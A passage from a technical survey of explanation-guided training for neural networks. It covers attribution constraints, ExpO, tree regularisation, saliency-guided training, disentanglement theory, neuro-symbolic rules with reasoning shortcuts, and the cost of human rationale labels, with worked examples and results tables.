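| Training | Accuracy on ordinary test | Accuracy on shifted test |
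|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.4% | 36.8% |
| Ranking loss from *Taking a HINT* | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| Random parts of the scene removed, no marks | 71.7% | 39.1% |
| Sufficiency | 71.9% | 40.9% |
| Alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% |
| All four objectives | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| All four objectives, random marks | 69.7% | 33.3% |

The last row is a control with random marks. These reduced accuracy, so the gain from human marks came from their content. Other researchers had found on this kind of task that random marks improved accuracy as much as human ones, which suggests that the extra loss in that work only reduced overfitting, regardless of what was marked. Gains were smaller for a stronger pretrained network, whose accuracy on the shifted test rose from 73.8% to 74.8%.

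Alignment alone added 4.8 points, so constraining attributions can change behaviour. But the network trained with all four objectives was the most accurate, even though its attributions agreed with the marks less than the ordinary network's did. Ying and colleagues explain this by looking at individual answers. When an explanation was faithful, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest agreement with the marks to about 90% at the highest, but when it was unfaithful, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy.

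### The 2026 comparison

In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues tested the same four objectives separately, using the clothing in each image as the marked evidence. Each dataset has ten classes and 20,000 training images. The shortcut (a coloured square, the background or a colour cast) matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, but only at the rate expected by chance in the main test. They trained a standard image network from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, repeating each setting with several random seeds. The detailed results below are for the standard network, but the transformer gave similar conclusions.

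Sufficiency raised accuracy the most on the main test, by an average of up to 4.8 points, compared with at most 1.6 for invariance and alignment. The uncertainty objective rarely helped. Most of the gains came when the shortcut was strong, since a network that hardly uses a shortcut has little to correct. Without a shortcut, no objective gave a noteworthy improvement. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when they were combined, unlike in the experiments of Ying and colleagues, although Dembinsky and colleagues did not tune the combination.

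Even these gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers reported results for the λ that gave each objective its highest accuracy on the main test. Someone with an unknown shortcut in their data would have no such test set for choosing λ.

To measure reliance directly, they showed the networks images with only the clothing and images with only the shortcut, and compared the accuracy on each:

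foreground preference = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on shortcut alone

Sufficiency moved this measure towards the clothing most consistently, especially for coloured squares and strong background shortcuts. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less consistent effects. Gains in accuracy often came with lower accuracy on test images where the shortcut still worked, as expected if the network had partly stopped using the shortcut.

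The ranking reversed for plausibility, which the researchers measured as the share of the attribution that falls on the clothing. Invariance and alignment raised it by up to 14 points on average, and sufficiency raised it much less. The size of the gain also depended on the attribution method. Training had constrained input gradients, and the improvement carried over to other gradient-based methods, but it was weaker and less consistent for three methods that hide parts of the image and measure the effect. If the networks had shifted their reliance to the clothing, those three methods should have shown a clear improvement too.

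Faithfulness followed neither pattern. To measure it, the researchers replaced an image's pixels in order of importance, once from most to least important and once in reverse. If an attribution is faithful, the prediction changes early in the first case and late in the second. On images with a strong background shortcut, sufficiency made the standard network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, yet all six attribution methods became less faithful to it. Invariance and alignment only sometimes made gradient-based attributions more faithful.

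Dembinsky and colleagues interpret the results through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target. When a network was not trained to agree with human outlines, its agreement with them may indicate that it has good reasons for its predictions. Training a network to agree with the outlines can increase the agreement without changing those reasons much.

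This does not rule out Ying and colleagues' favourable result for alignment. Their network received a list of detected objects instead of pixels, so each attribution referred to a whole object, and they caution that their conclusions may not extend to pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues also acknowledge that better targets may exist. They cite work on detecting cracks in materials, where the target came from the physical stress around the crack's tip instead of a human outline.

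### Why a colour cast resists both approaches

Masking out the background removes a coloured square in the corner but not a colour cast, which also covers the clothing. The network can still use the cast as a shortcut. Constraining the attributions doesn't prevent this either, because an attribution shows where the evidence is but not which property of it the network uses.

Two neighbouring pixels on a shirt have brightness a and b. One network computes a − b, which responds to an edge and so to the shirt's shape. Another computes a + b, which responds to the overall tint. Their input gradients are (1, −1) and (1, 1). A heat map normally shows only the size of each gradient, so both networks have the same map, with all the attribution on the shirt. Invariance and alignment losses are therefore equal for the two networks. If the tint matches the class in nearly every training image, the label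 loss does little to favour the network that uses shape.

In the experiments, sufficiency lost most of its advantage on colour casts, and the gains from invariance and alignment were small and inconsistent. A more detailed outline would not help, because the shortcut and the right evidence occupy the same pixels. The single-pixel penalty of Rieger and colleagues can distinguish colour from shape, but it left accuracy on ColorMNIST at 31%. Randomly tinting the training images would break the link between colour and class directly, much as random compression did for the prototype networks. Either remedy requires someone to realise that the shortcut is colour, which a heat map highlighting the shirt does not show.

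## Loss terms that need no explanation labels

A person can label a shortcut only after noticing it. Some loss terms need no such labels because they constrain the form of an explanation rather than its content. For example, a loss term can push a network toward functions that a linear model or a small decision tree can imitate.

### Fitting a linear model around each input

ExpO, the method of Plumb and colleagues, is meant for explainers such as LIME. If the network's output bends sharply near an input, no linear model fits well there and the explanation is inaccurate. ExpO therefore runs a simplified explainer during training. For each training example x, it:

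1. draws m random points x′ near x,
2. runs the network f on them,
3. finds the linear function g that best fits the outputs,
4. adds the average squared error of g on those points to the loss as a penalty.

The best-fitting g has an exact formula, so training can calculate how the penalty would change with each of the network's weights.

ExpO penalises bends in a network's output but not steep slopes. Suppose a network scores loan applications, and its scores at three evenly spaced incomes are 0, 3 and 0. The best-fitting line is flat at 1, which leaves errors of 1, 2 and 1 and a penalty of (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. Scores of 0, 10 and 20 change much faster but lie on a straight line, so their penalty is zero. Plumb and colleagues also tried the usual penalties on large weights, which had little effect on the quality of explanations.

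With d features, the calculation for one example takes on the order of d³ + d²m operations. The number of points, m, has to grow with d, because a linear function can pass exactly through a few points, which would make the penalty zero. Doubling the number of features therefore multiplies the number of operations by about eight. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so each training step would take over 10¹⁵ operations per image. A faster version varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, so the number of operations in the fit no longer depends on d. On a dataset with 90 features, this made each training step twice as fast.

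Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven datasets where the task is to predict a number, such as a house price. ExpO reduced the error of LIME's explanations on new examples by 28% to 97%. The paper summarises the improvement as at least 25%, though a few gains with a second explainer, MAPLE, were closer to 20%. Predictions became more accurate on three of the datasets and stayed about the same on the rest. On an eighth dataset, about deaths in hospital, ExpO reduced LIME's error by about 70%, and accuracy was 83.4% with ExpO and 83.0% without it. The version that needs less computation usually improved explanations less, and its accuracy on this dataset was 82.0%.

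Plumb and colleagues also compared ExpO with a self-explaining network, whose stability penalty requires a special architecture. When ExpO's penalty was strong enough to lower its network's accuracy to the self-explaining network's level, that network was easier for LIME to explain. But a self-explaining network provides its own explanations. These had about a hundredth of the error of LIME's explanations for the ExpO network, though they were almost 90 times less stable. Plumb and colleagues call the results generally comparable, which obscures these large differences.

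In a user study of ExpO, people recruited online tried to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time. An explanation showed them how much each change should raise the price. The researchers excluded six people who had probably clicked at random, which left 54. Participants needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. 28 participants found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary model's, and 15 had no preference. Some of those who preferred the ordinary model liked how quickly they could finish, probably because its predictions sometimes jumped unpredictably to the target.

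This study is good evidence that ExpO helps people predict how a model will respond. The researchers hid the feature names so that participants could not use what they knew about houses. The study therefore could not test whether people notice when a model relies on the wrong feature.

### Making a network easy to imitate with a decision tree

A decision tree classifies an example by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the patient's breathing rate above 25?" Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained networks that a small tree can imitate. Their method, tree regularisation, records the network's predictions on the training data, fits a tree that reproduces them, and counts how many questions the tree asks on average. If six out of ten patients need one question and four need two, the average is 1.4. Training minimises

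label loss + λ × average number of questions

Fitting a tree is not differentiable, so Wu and colleagues train a second, small network to predict the average from the first network's weights, and use the gradient of that prediction. The second network is trained on the first network's weights from recent training steps and on random weights, each paired with the true average. Retraining it only once every 25 passes through the data kept the extra time on a speech dataset to about 4%.

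The researchers used networks that process a sequence of measurements over time. One task used the records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Among networks that a decision tree of 2 to 10 questions could imitate, those trained with tree regularisation had AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those trained with ordinary weight penalties. The tree-regularised networks were also noticeably more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the labels.

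A sepsis specialist looked at two of the trees. The tree that predicted who would need a ventilator used measures of breathing, which he considered sensible. The tree that predicted deaths in hospital gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with it. These predictions led to hypotheses about how information missing from the records had affected training.

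However, the high AUC was measured for the network, not for the tree that supplies the short list of questions. The tree's predictions matched the network's in 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task, with the lowest agreement for deaths in hospital. The odd pattern that the specialist noticed may therefore come partly from the tree.

Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, deal with poor fits by using a separate tree for each of several regions of the data. This version needs someone who knows the field to define the regions. Plumb and colleagues add that small trees are difficult for LIME to explain, because a tree's output jumps whenever an answer changes from no to yes, and LIME's linear model fits badly around a jump. A network can thus be simple in one form, such as a tree, and complicated in another, such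 as a linear model, and researchers have to choose the form before training.

The penalty also doesn't depend on what the questions are about. A tree whose only question is "is there water in the background?" is as short as one whose only question is "does the bird have webbed feet?", so both get the same penalty.

### Masking what the network uses least

Input gradients are often noisy, with small values scattered over parts of an image that hardly matter. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, try to remove this noise during training. At each step, the algorithm finds the k input features with the smallest gradients, replaces them with random values and runs the network on the altered copy. Training minimises

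label loss + λ × Σ p log(p / p̃)

where p and p̃ are the predicted probabilities for the original and the altered copy, and the sum runs over the classes. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. If the probability of "waterbird" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. The network therefore learns to ignore the features it already used least. On CIFAR-10, this made training take about three times as long and doubled the memory needed.

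On handwritten digits, blacking out the pixels ranked most important reduced accuracy faster after this training, whichever gradient-based method ranked them. For text, Ismail and colleagues used ERASER's two faithfulness scores, comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). The table shows the results for input gradients.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: ordinary, guided | Sufficiency: ordinary, guided | Sufficiency of random words |
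|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.200, 0.240 | 0.042, 0.013 | 0.294 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.007, 0.008 | 0.012, 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.117, 0.126 | 0.420, 0.387 | 0.366 |

The improvement is clear only for film reviews. On the other two datasets, randomly chosen words had better sufficiency than the words with the largest gradients, with or without the new training.

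Results also depended on the architecture. On ten artificial time-series datasets where the researchers knew which values were informative, the training helped convolutional networks, but transformers did worse in nine of twelve comparisons.

Later tests of saliency-guided training by other researchers are not very encouraging. *TimeX++* (2024) scored how well attributions found the relevant parts of artificial time series, out of a maximum of 1. Gradients from networks with saliency-guided training scored 0.53 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.75 and 0.58. The attribution methods differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. *Beyond Sufficiency* (July 2026) found that saliency-guided training was competitive on some measures but less consistent across datasets than newer methods. The training may have a separate benefit, since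 *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that it made digit classifiers more resistant to images altered to fool them.

Saliency-guided training can also strengthen a shortcut. The earlier toy network has a weight of 0.2 on the bird and 0.8 on the background. The bird has the smaller gradient, so the algorithm replaces it with a random value and penalises any change in the prediction. This pushes the bird's weight towards zero. The heat map becomes cleaner and more faithful because the network comes to use only the background.

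### Looking for the factors behind unlabelled data

The goal of disentanglement is to make each internal unit track one factor of the data, such as an object's size or colour. If this worked on unlabelled images, the units could form a concept bottleneck without anyone labelling concepts.

Most methods start from a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image x into a mean μ and a variance σ² for each unit. The program draws a random value z for each unit from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and a decoder rebuilds the image from these values. The β-VAE, introduced by Higgins and colleagues in 2017, minimises

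reconstruction error + β × KL divergence between q(z | x) and N(0, 1)

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution and N(0, 1) is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. For each unit, the divergence is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A unit that gives μ = 0 and σ² = 1 for every image carries no information and adds no penalty. A unit with μ = 2 and σ² = 0.1 has a penalty of 2.7. With β = 4, it has to reduce the reconstruction error by more than 10.8 to lower the total loss. This heavy penalty on information is meant to make the loss lowest when each factor in an image has its own unit.

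*Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains that a β-VAE with β = 1 is an ordinary variational autoencoder, and that raising β makes the reconstructed images less accurate. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) found that separating the factors generally required β above 1, but that too high a value was harmful. It also found that the quality of the reconstructed images was a poor guide to whether the factors were separate. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) proposes starting with a tight limit on how much information the encoder passes on and loosening it during training, which lets the encoder learn one factor at a time.

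### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning disentangled factors from images alone cannot work in general. Any two or more independent factors z with a continuous distribution can be transformed, in infinitely many ways, into new variables that have exactly the same distribution but each depend on every original factor. A decoder that first undoes the transformation produces exactly the same images, so a method trained only on images cannot identify which set of variables is the original one.

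The simplest example has two factors, size z₁ and brightness z₂, each with an independent standard normal distribution. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and since they are jointly normal, they are independent. So u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution as size and brightness, but changing u₁ alone changes both size and brightness, and a person would have to call u₁ something like "large and bright".

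The β-VAE loss may not separate the two descriptions either. An object with size 1 and brightness 1 has u₁ = 1.41 and u₂ = 0. The squared means sum to 2 in both descriptions, so the KL term is also the same if the encoder's variances are all equal. The KL terms can differ if the encoder needs to be more precise about size than about brightness, because the encoder gives each unit separate noise and a rotation would mix size and brightness within each unit. A built-in preference like this is called an inductive bias. It can lead training to the right factors, but only if it suits the data.

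Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how often this happens in practice. They used six methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, on seven datasets of mostly simple images with known factors. The method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

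Some models did separate the factors well, but the researchers could not reliably identify them using reconstruction error or the other measures available without labels. Settings that did best on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another dataset 59% of the time, or 55% if the disentanglement score changed too. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), notes that the scores do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

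### A hundred labels or a set of pairs

The theorem no longer applies if a few images have labels for their factors. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four of these datasets and found that 100 labelled images (between 0.01% and 0.5% of each dataset) were enough to select good models.

Using the labels in training usually worked better than using them only for selection. The researchers added a loss that ties the first unit to the first factor, the second to the second, and so on, which also gives each unit a name. With 100 labelled images, this beat selection in 70.5% of comparisons. Training on the labelled images alone did worse, so the unlabelled images still helped.

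The labels did not have to be precise. Training on them still beat selection in 67.5% of comparisons when each label had a 10% chance of being random, and in 64.8% when the labels used at most five values per factor. When the labels covered only two of the factors, the two approaches tied. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more factors roughly rather than fewer exactly. But their images are much simpler than photographs of birds, and the people choosing the labels knew every factor, whereas real concept lists are rarely complete.

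Pairs of images can replace the labels. Usually only some factors change between nearby frames of a video. Suppose two images show objects of size 1, one with brightness 1 and the other with brightness −1. In a model whose units encode size and brightness, only one unit changes. In the rotated description, the values go from (1.41, 0) to (0, 1.41), so both units change. The pair therefore favours the original factors, even without a label for which factor changed.

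Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that, with unlimited pairs, knowing how many factors differ in each pair is enough. Their practical method estimates even this number. It measures how far each unit's distribution moves between the two images and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest movements. If two units move by 0.1 and 3, the threshold is 1.55, so the method treats the first unit as unchanged and gives it the same averaged distribution for both images. It then applies the β-VAE loss to both images. In experiments with more than 15,000 models on five datasets, including images of a real robot arm, the method reliably recovered the factors, and the researchers could choose good models without labels.

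The proof requires the pairs to vary enough. If size and brightness always change together or stay fixed together, the pairs cannot be used to tell them apart, and the rotated description still fits equally well. Knowing more about the pairs gives stronger guarantees for a particular factor. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) shows that training on pairs known to share a factor can ensure that the factor stays fixed whenever its unit does. Training on pairs known to differ only in that factor can ensure that changing the unit changes only that factor.

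Even with perfect pairs, the units have no names, and the theorem allows the model to reorder or rescale them. The other losses in this section can make a network smoother, easier to imitate or less dependent on minor features, but they do not indicate which of two equally simple descriptions a person has in mind. Logical rules provide some of that information, although a network can satisfy a correct rule with the wrong concepts.

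## Logical rules and knowledge bases as supervision

A rule such as "birds with webbed feet are waterbirds" applies to every photograph in the dataset, whereas a concept label applies to only one. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network, which estimates concepts from the raw input, with rules that connect those concepts to the answer. People have to write the rules but don't have to label the concepts in each example.

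### Learning digits from their sums

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić et al., 2018) extends a logic programming language so that neural networks can supply some of its facts. One of its examples is adding two handwritten digits. Each training example has two images and a label for their sum, but no label for either digit. A network looks at each image separately and gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. A fixed rule then combines the digits into a sum, which is z if one image shows x, the other shows y, and x + y = z.

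To get the probability of a sum, the program adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that produce it. Suppose the label is 8 and the network gives these probabilities:

| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The pairs 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 both give 8, so its probability is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

and the loss is −log 0.54 = 0.62. Raising the first image's probability of being a 3 increases the total at a rate of 0.7, while raising its probability of being a 5 increases it at a rate of only 0.3. Training therefore pushes the first image towards 3. The label would fit 5 + 3 equally well, but other training pairs can rule that out.

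DeepProbLog learned faster and reached a higher F1 score than an ordinary image network that classified the images into the 19 possible sums. After a small change to the rules, it could add three-digit numbers without further training. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) later measured F1 scores of 0.99 for the digits and 0.98 for the sums. A person can check a wrong sum by looking at the two digits that DeepProbLog's network predicted, but how the network recognises digits remains opaque.

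The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Two digits have 100 combinations, but 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million. DeepProbLog reduces the computation by converting the rules into a compact circuit of additions and multiplications, but training time can still rise quickly. When the network learned one step of a sorting program, training took 11 seconds with lists of two numbers and 245 seconds with lists of six. The finished program sorted lists of 64 numbers perfectly.

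### Penalising broken rules

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, put the rule in the training loss instead. Their semantic loss treats each output as the probability of an independent yes-or-no event and computes

semantic loss = −log(probability that the outputs satisfy the rule)

A logical rule might be that birds with webbed feet are waterbirds. If a network gives "webbed feet" a probability of 0.9 and "waterbird" 0.2, the probability of breaking the rule is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the loss is −log(1 − 0.72) = 1.27. Raising "waterbird" to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.09, and lowering "webbed feet" to 0.1 instead lowers it to 0.08, so the rule alone does not determine which output was wrong.

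Xu and colleagues tested rules about what counts as a valid answer. For handwritten digits, the rule was that exactly one of the ten classes is correct, which also applies to unlabelled images. In the second task, the network had to find the shortest route through a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing, and the rule was that the output must be a connected route between the correct endpoints. In the last task, the network predicted how a person would rank four kinds of sushi, and the rule was that the output must be a complete ranking.

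| Measure | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Digit accuracy, 100 labelled images | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| Digit accuracy, all images labelled | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Valid routes | 7.0% | 69.9% |
| Fully correct routes | 5.6% | 28.5% |
| Valid rankings | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Fully correct rankings | 1.0% | 13.6% |

The rule helped with digits only when labels were scarce. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3% with 100 labels, so most of that gain probably came from pushing the network toward confident predictions. The semantic loss made a large difference for routes and rankings, where the simpler penalty has no obvious equivalent, but 30% of the routes still broke the rule.

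*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. DeepProbLog gives zero probability to any answer that breaks the rules. The semantic loss doesn't guarantee this, but users can discard the rules after training, so predictions take less compute. Both can use rules that link concepts to answers, and both encourage the network to learn concepts that fit the rules.

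Logic Tensor Networks, another common method, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The penalty can then depend on how the rule is written, whereas the semantic loss is the same for any two rules with the same logical meaning. When Xu and colleagues tried a method similar to Logic Tensor Networks on the digit rule, one version gave the same value for every prediction, so the network could learn nothing from it.

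### Knowledge that shapes attributions

Domain knowledge can also provide the target for an explanation loss. In crack-detection work cited by Dembinsky and colleagues, Talies et al. trained a network's Grad-CAM heat maps to match the continuously varying stress field. Dembinsky and colleagues report that guiding explanations has moderately improved performance in crack detection and medical imaging but reduced it in some settings.

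A knowledge graph, which records how things are related, can serve a similar purpose. Suppose a network predicts a drug's effect from the activity of many genes, and the graph links genes that are known to interact. An explanation loss can then favour similar attributions for linked genes:

Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)², summed over linked genes i and j

If two linked genes have attributions of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.64. If the attributions are equal, the penalty is zero, whether both are 0.5 or both are 0. The graph therefore specifies which genes should have similar attributions, but not how large those attributions should be. A wrong link between a relevant gene and an irrelevant one would push the network to increase the irrelevant gene's attribution.

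Other models can also supply knowledge, although, as Debole and colleagues found, concept labels from vision-language models are often unreliable.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A network can follow a correct rule and give the right answer to every training example while getting every concept wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* illustrates this with exclusive-or (XOR). The input is two images of a 0 or a 1, and the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

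| True digits | Correct answer | Digits the network reads | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The table covers every possible case, so more training data would not reveal the mistake. Using the same network for both images doesn't help either. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It arises because the labels and rules fit more than one set of concepts, much as unlabelled images fit more than one set of factors in Locatello and colleagues' theorem. Unlike the shortcuts in earlier sections, it doesn't require a misleading feature such as a lake in the background.

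If the task is addition instead, swapping the digits turns 0 + 0 into 1 + 1, and the answer is wrong. This argument extends to all ten digits if one network reads both images. Two copies of the same digit add up to an even number from 0 to 18, and each digit gives a different sum. A network that gets all such pairs right must therefore read every digit correctly. But a network that makes few errors in the sums can still make more errors in the digits. For sums of two digits, the best known upper bound on digit errors grows with the square root of the errors in the sums, so reducing the errors in the sums a hundredfold lowers the bound only about tenfold.

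Reasoning shortcuts can be dangerous when people reuse the learned concepts for another task. Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and its network classifies pedestrians as red lights. The car always stops correctly, though its explanation is wrong when it stops for a pedestrian. If engineers then put the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians.

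### How often this happens

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato, Vergari and colleagues measured how often trained networks learn reasoning shortcuts. They used digit addition and a three-digit version of XOR, in which the answer is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. The training data covered every combination of digits. For each method, they collected 30 networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly and checked the concepts these networks had learned.

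| Setting | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit XOR, inputs processed together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digit addition, images processed together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, inputs processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The XOR result is striking because the networks received the true digits instead of images and only had to copy them. But for each of the eight possible inputs, four of the eight possible outputs give the right label. A network can therefore fit all the labels in 4⁸ = 65,536 ways, and only one of them copies the digits.

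Processing each digit separately with the same network leaves far fewer possibilities. The network can still swap 0 and 1 everywhere. With two digits, the changes cancel out, but with three, the swap turns 0, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 1 and changes the answer.

Even a network that processes each digit separately can misread the digits if the training data leave out some combinations. In another test, the researchers used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and each pair had either two even digits or two odd ones. If 4 and 8 appear only with each other, for example, a network can read them as 5 and 7, because both pairs add up to 12. F1 scores were between 85% and 99% for the sums but below 1% for the digits.

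Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Its F1 score was 71.4% for the actions but only 39.4% for the concepts.

### Which remedies work

Adding a task that uses the same concepts can rule out wrong solutions. Two digits that sum to 8 could be 3 and 5 or 2 and 6, but if their product is also 15, they must be 3 and 5. In a small test with three pairs of digits, networks trained only on sums had concept F1 scores of about 0%, and those trained only on products scored 38% to 78%. Training on both raised the scores to between 98% and 100%. This requires a second set of labels and a second rule, which may not exist outside arithmetic.

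Adding some concept labels sometimes helps, but labels alone can be surprisingly ineffective. The table shows concept F1 scores for the test with 16 pairs. The even-use penalty encourages a network to use all digits equally often.

| Extra training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Concept labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Even-use penalty | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
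| Both | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |

Training a network to rebuild the image from its concepts did not help by itself. It can stop the network from merging two digits into one concept, but not from swapping digits, because swapped digits contain just as much information as correct ones.

On the driving scenes, concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4% to 60.5% and lowered the action score from 71.4% to 68.2%. In many scenes where the car could turn left, annotators had wrongly marked the concepts needed for that decision as absent, and the network learned to do the same.

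A newer method needs far fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) combines rules with prototypes and uses one labelled example of each concept. The method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on addition with even and odd pairs, and from 25% to 94% on the Kand-Logic task. The theoretical argument for it assumes that examples of the same concept lie close together in the network's representation.

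Researchers can also check for reasoning shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) does this by testing whether more than one assignment of concepts satisfies the rules. If every rule still holds after two concept values are swapped, the labels are not enough to distinguish them. If no such swap exists, more complicated shortcuts are still possible.

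### When the network learns the rules too

An ordinary concept bottleneck learns its rules from data, because training sets the weights that connect the concepts to the answer. Without concept labels, it can then combine wrong concepts with wrong rules. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if five conditions hold:

- The input always shows clearly which concepts are present.
- The true concepts always determine the answer.
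- No other combination of concepts and rules fits all the training data, apart from renaming or reordering the concepts.
- The network cannot become more confident in an answer by mixing two sets of concepts that imply different answers.
- Training finds the best possible fit.

Even then, a person has to name the concepts, because a network can label every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 if its rules swap them too.

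The third condition is especially hard to meet. For the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 reasoning shortcuts if the correct rule is fixed, and about 100,000 if the network also learns the rule.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. Digit addition meets the third condition, and a concept bottleneck without concept labels achieved an F1 score of 0.99 for the digits and learned the addition rule perfectly. When it only had to decide whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 for the answers and 0.09 for the digits. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, scored 0.99 for the answers and 0.43 for the digits. The second task depends only on whether each digit is odd, so a network can solve it without distinguishing 3 from 5.

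Learned rules can also fail on new combinations. In one test, the training data had no pairs in which an even digit was followed by an odd one. A network can fit these data by reading odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracting the second value from the first. This works for all the training pairs but gives −1 for the missing ones.

| Extra supervision | F1 on familiar combinations | F1 on missing combinations |
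|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rules | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Rules and all concept labels | 0.97 | 0.97 |

To supervise the rules, the researchers trained the final layer to produce the right answer from the true digits. Several remedies that need no labels, including reconstructing the image and the even-use penalty, did not make the concepts more accurate. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to treat altered copies of an image alike, did stop the network from merging different digits.

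### Where usable rules exist

Rules are easiest to write when people have already defined the task formally, as in arithmetic, route planning and traffic law. Categories that form a hierarchy also provide rules, such as "every duck is a bird". Many other fields have only rules with exceptions. For example, the rule that waterbirds have webbed feet holds for most ducks but not for herons.

The 2023 analysis of reasoning shortcuts assumes that the rules are correct, and so do the tests above that supply rules. A small example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose someone writes the wrong rule that a bird is a waterbird exactly when it has webbed feet. The probability of "waterbird" then equals the probability w of webbed feet. For a photograph of a heron labelled "waterbird", the loss is

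−log w

If the network correctly sets w = 0.1 for a heron, the loss is 2.3. Training can reduce the loss only by raising w, so the network learns to predict that herons have webbed feet.

The rule that all birds with webbed feet are waterbirds is true in this example but incomplete, because it does not cover birds without webbed feet. If the rule layer divides the probability equally between the two answers for those birds, the loss for the heron is

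−log(w + (1 − w)/2)

This is 0.60 when w = 0.1 and zero when w = 1, so training still pushes the network towards the wrong concept.

The semantic loss avoids this particular problem. If the answer is "waterbird", the incomplete rule holds whether or not the bird has webbed feet, so the loss is zero for any w. For a landbird, the loss is lowest when w = 0. A network can therefore satisfy the rule and fit every label while reporting "no webbed feet" for every bird, including ducks. Correcting it would take at least a few labelled photographs of webbed feet.

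## The cost and reliability of human explanation labels

Where no exact rule is available, people have to supply the reasons one example at a time. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, measured how much time this adds. Four annotators classified film reviews as positive or negative, with or without highlighting the phrases that justified the answer. Three took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long when they highlighted phrases. The fourth, the fastest at plain labelling, took 4.5 times as long. Doing both at once was quicker than doing them separately, because annotators already have to find some evidence to choose a label.

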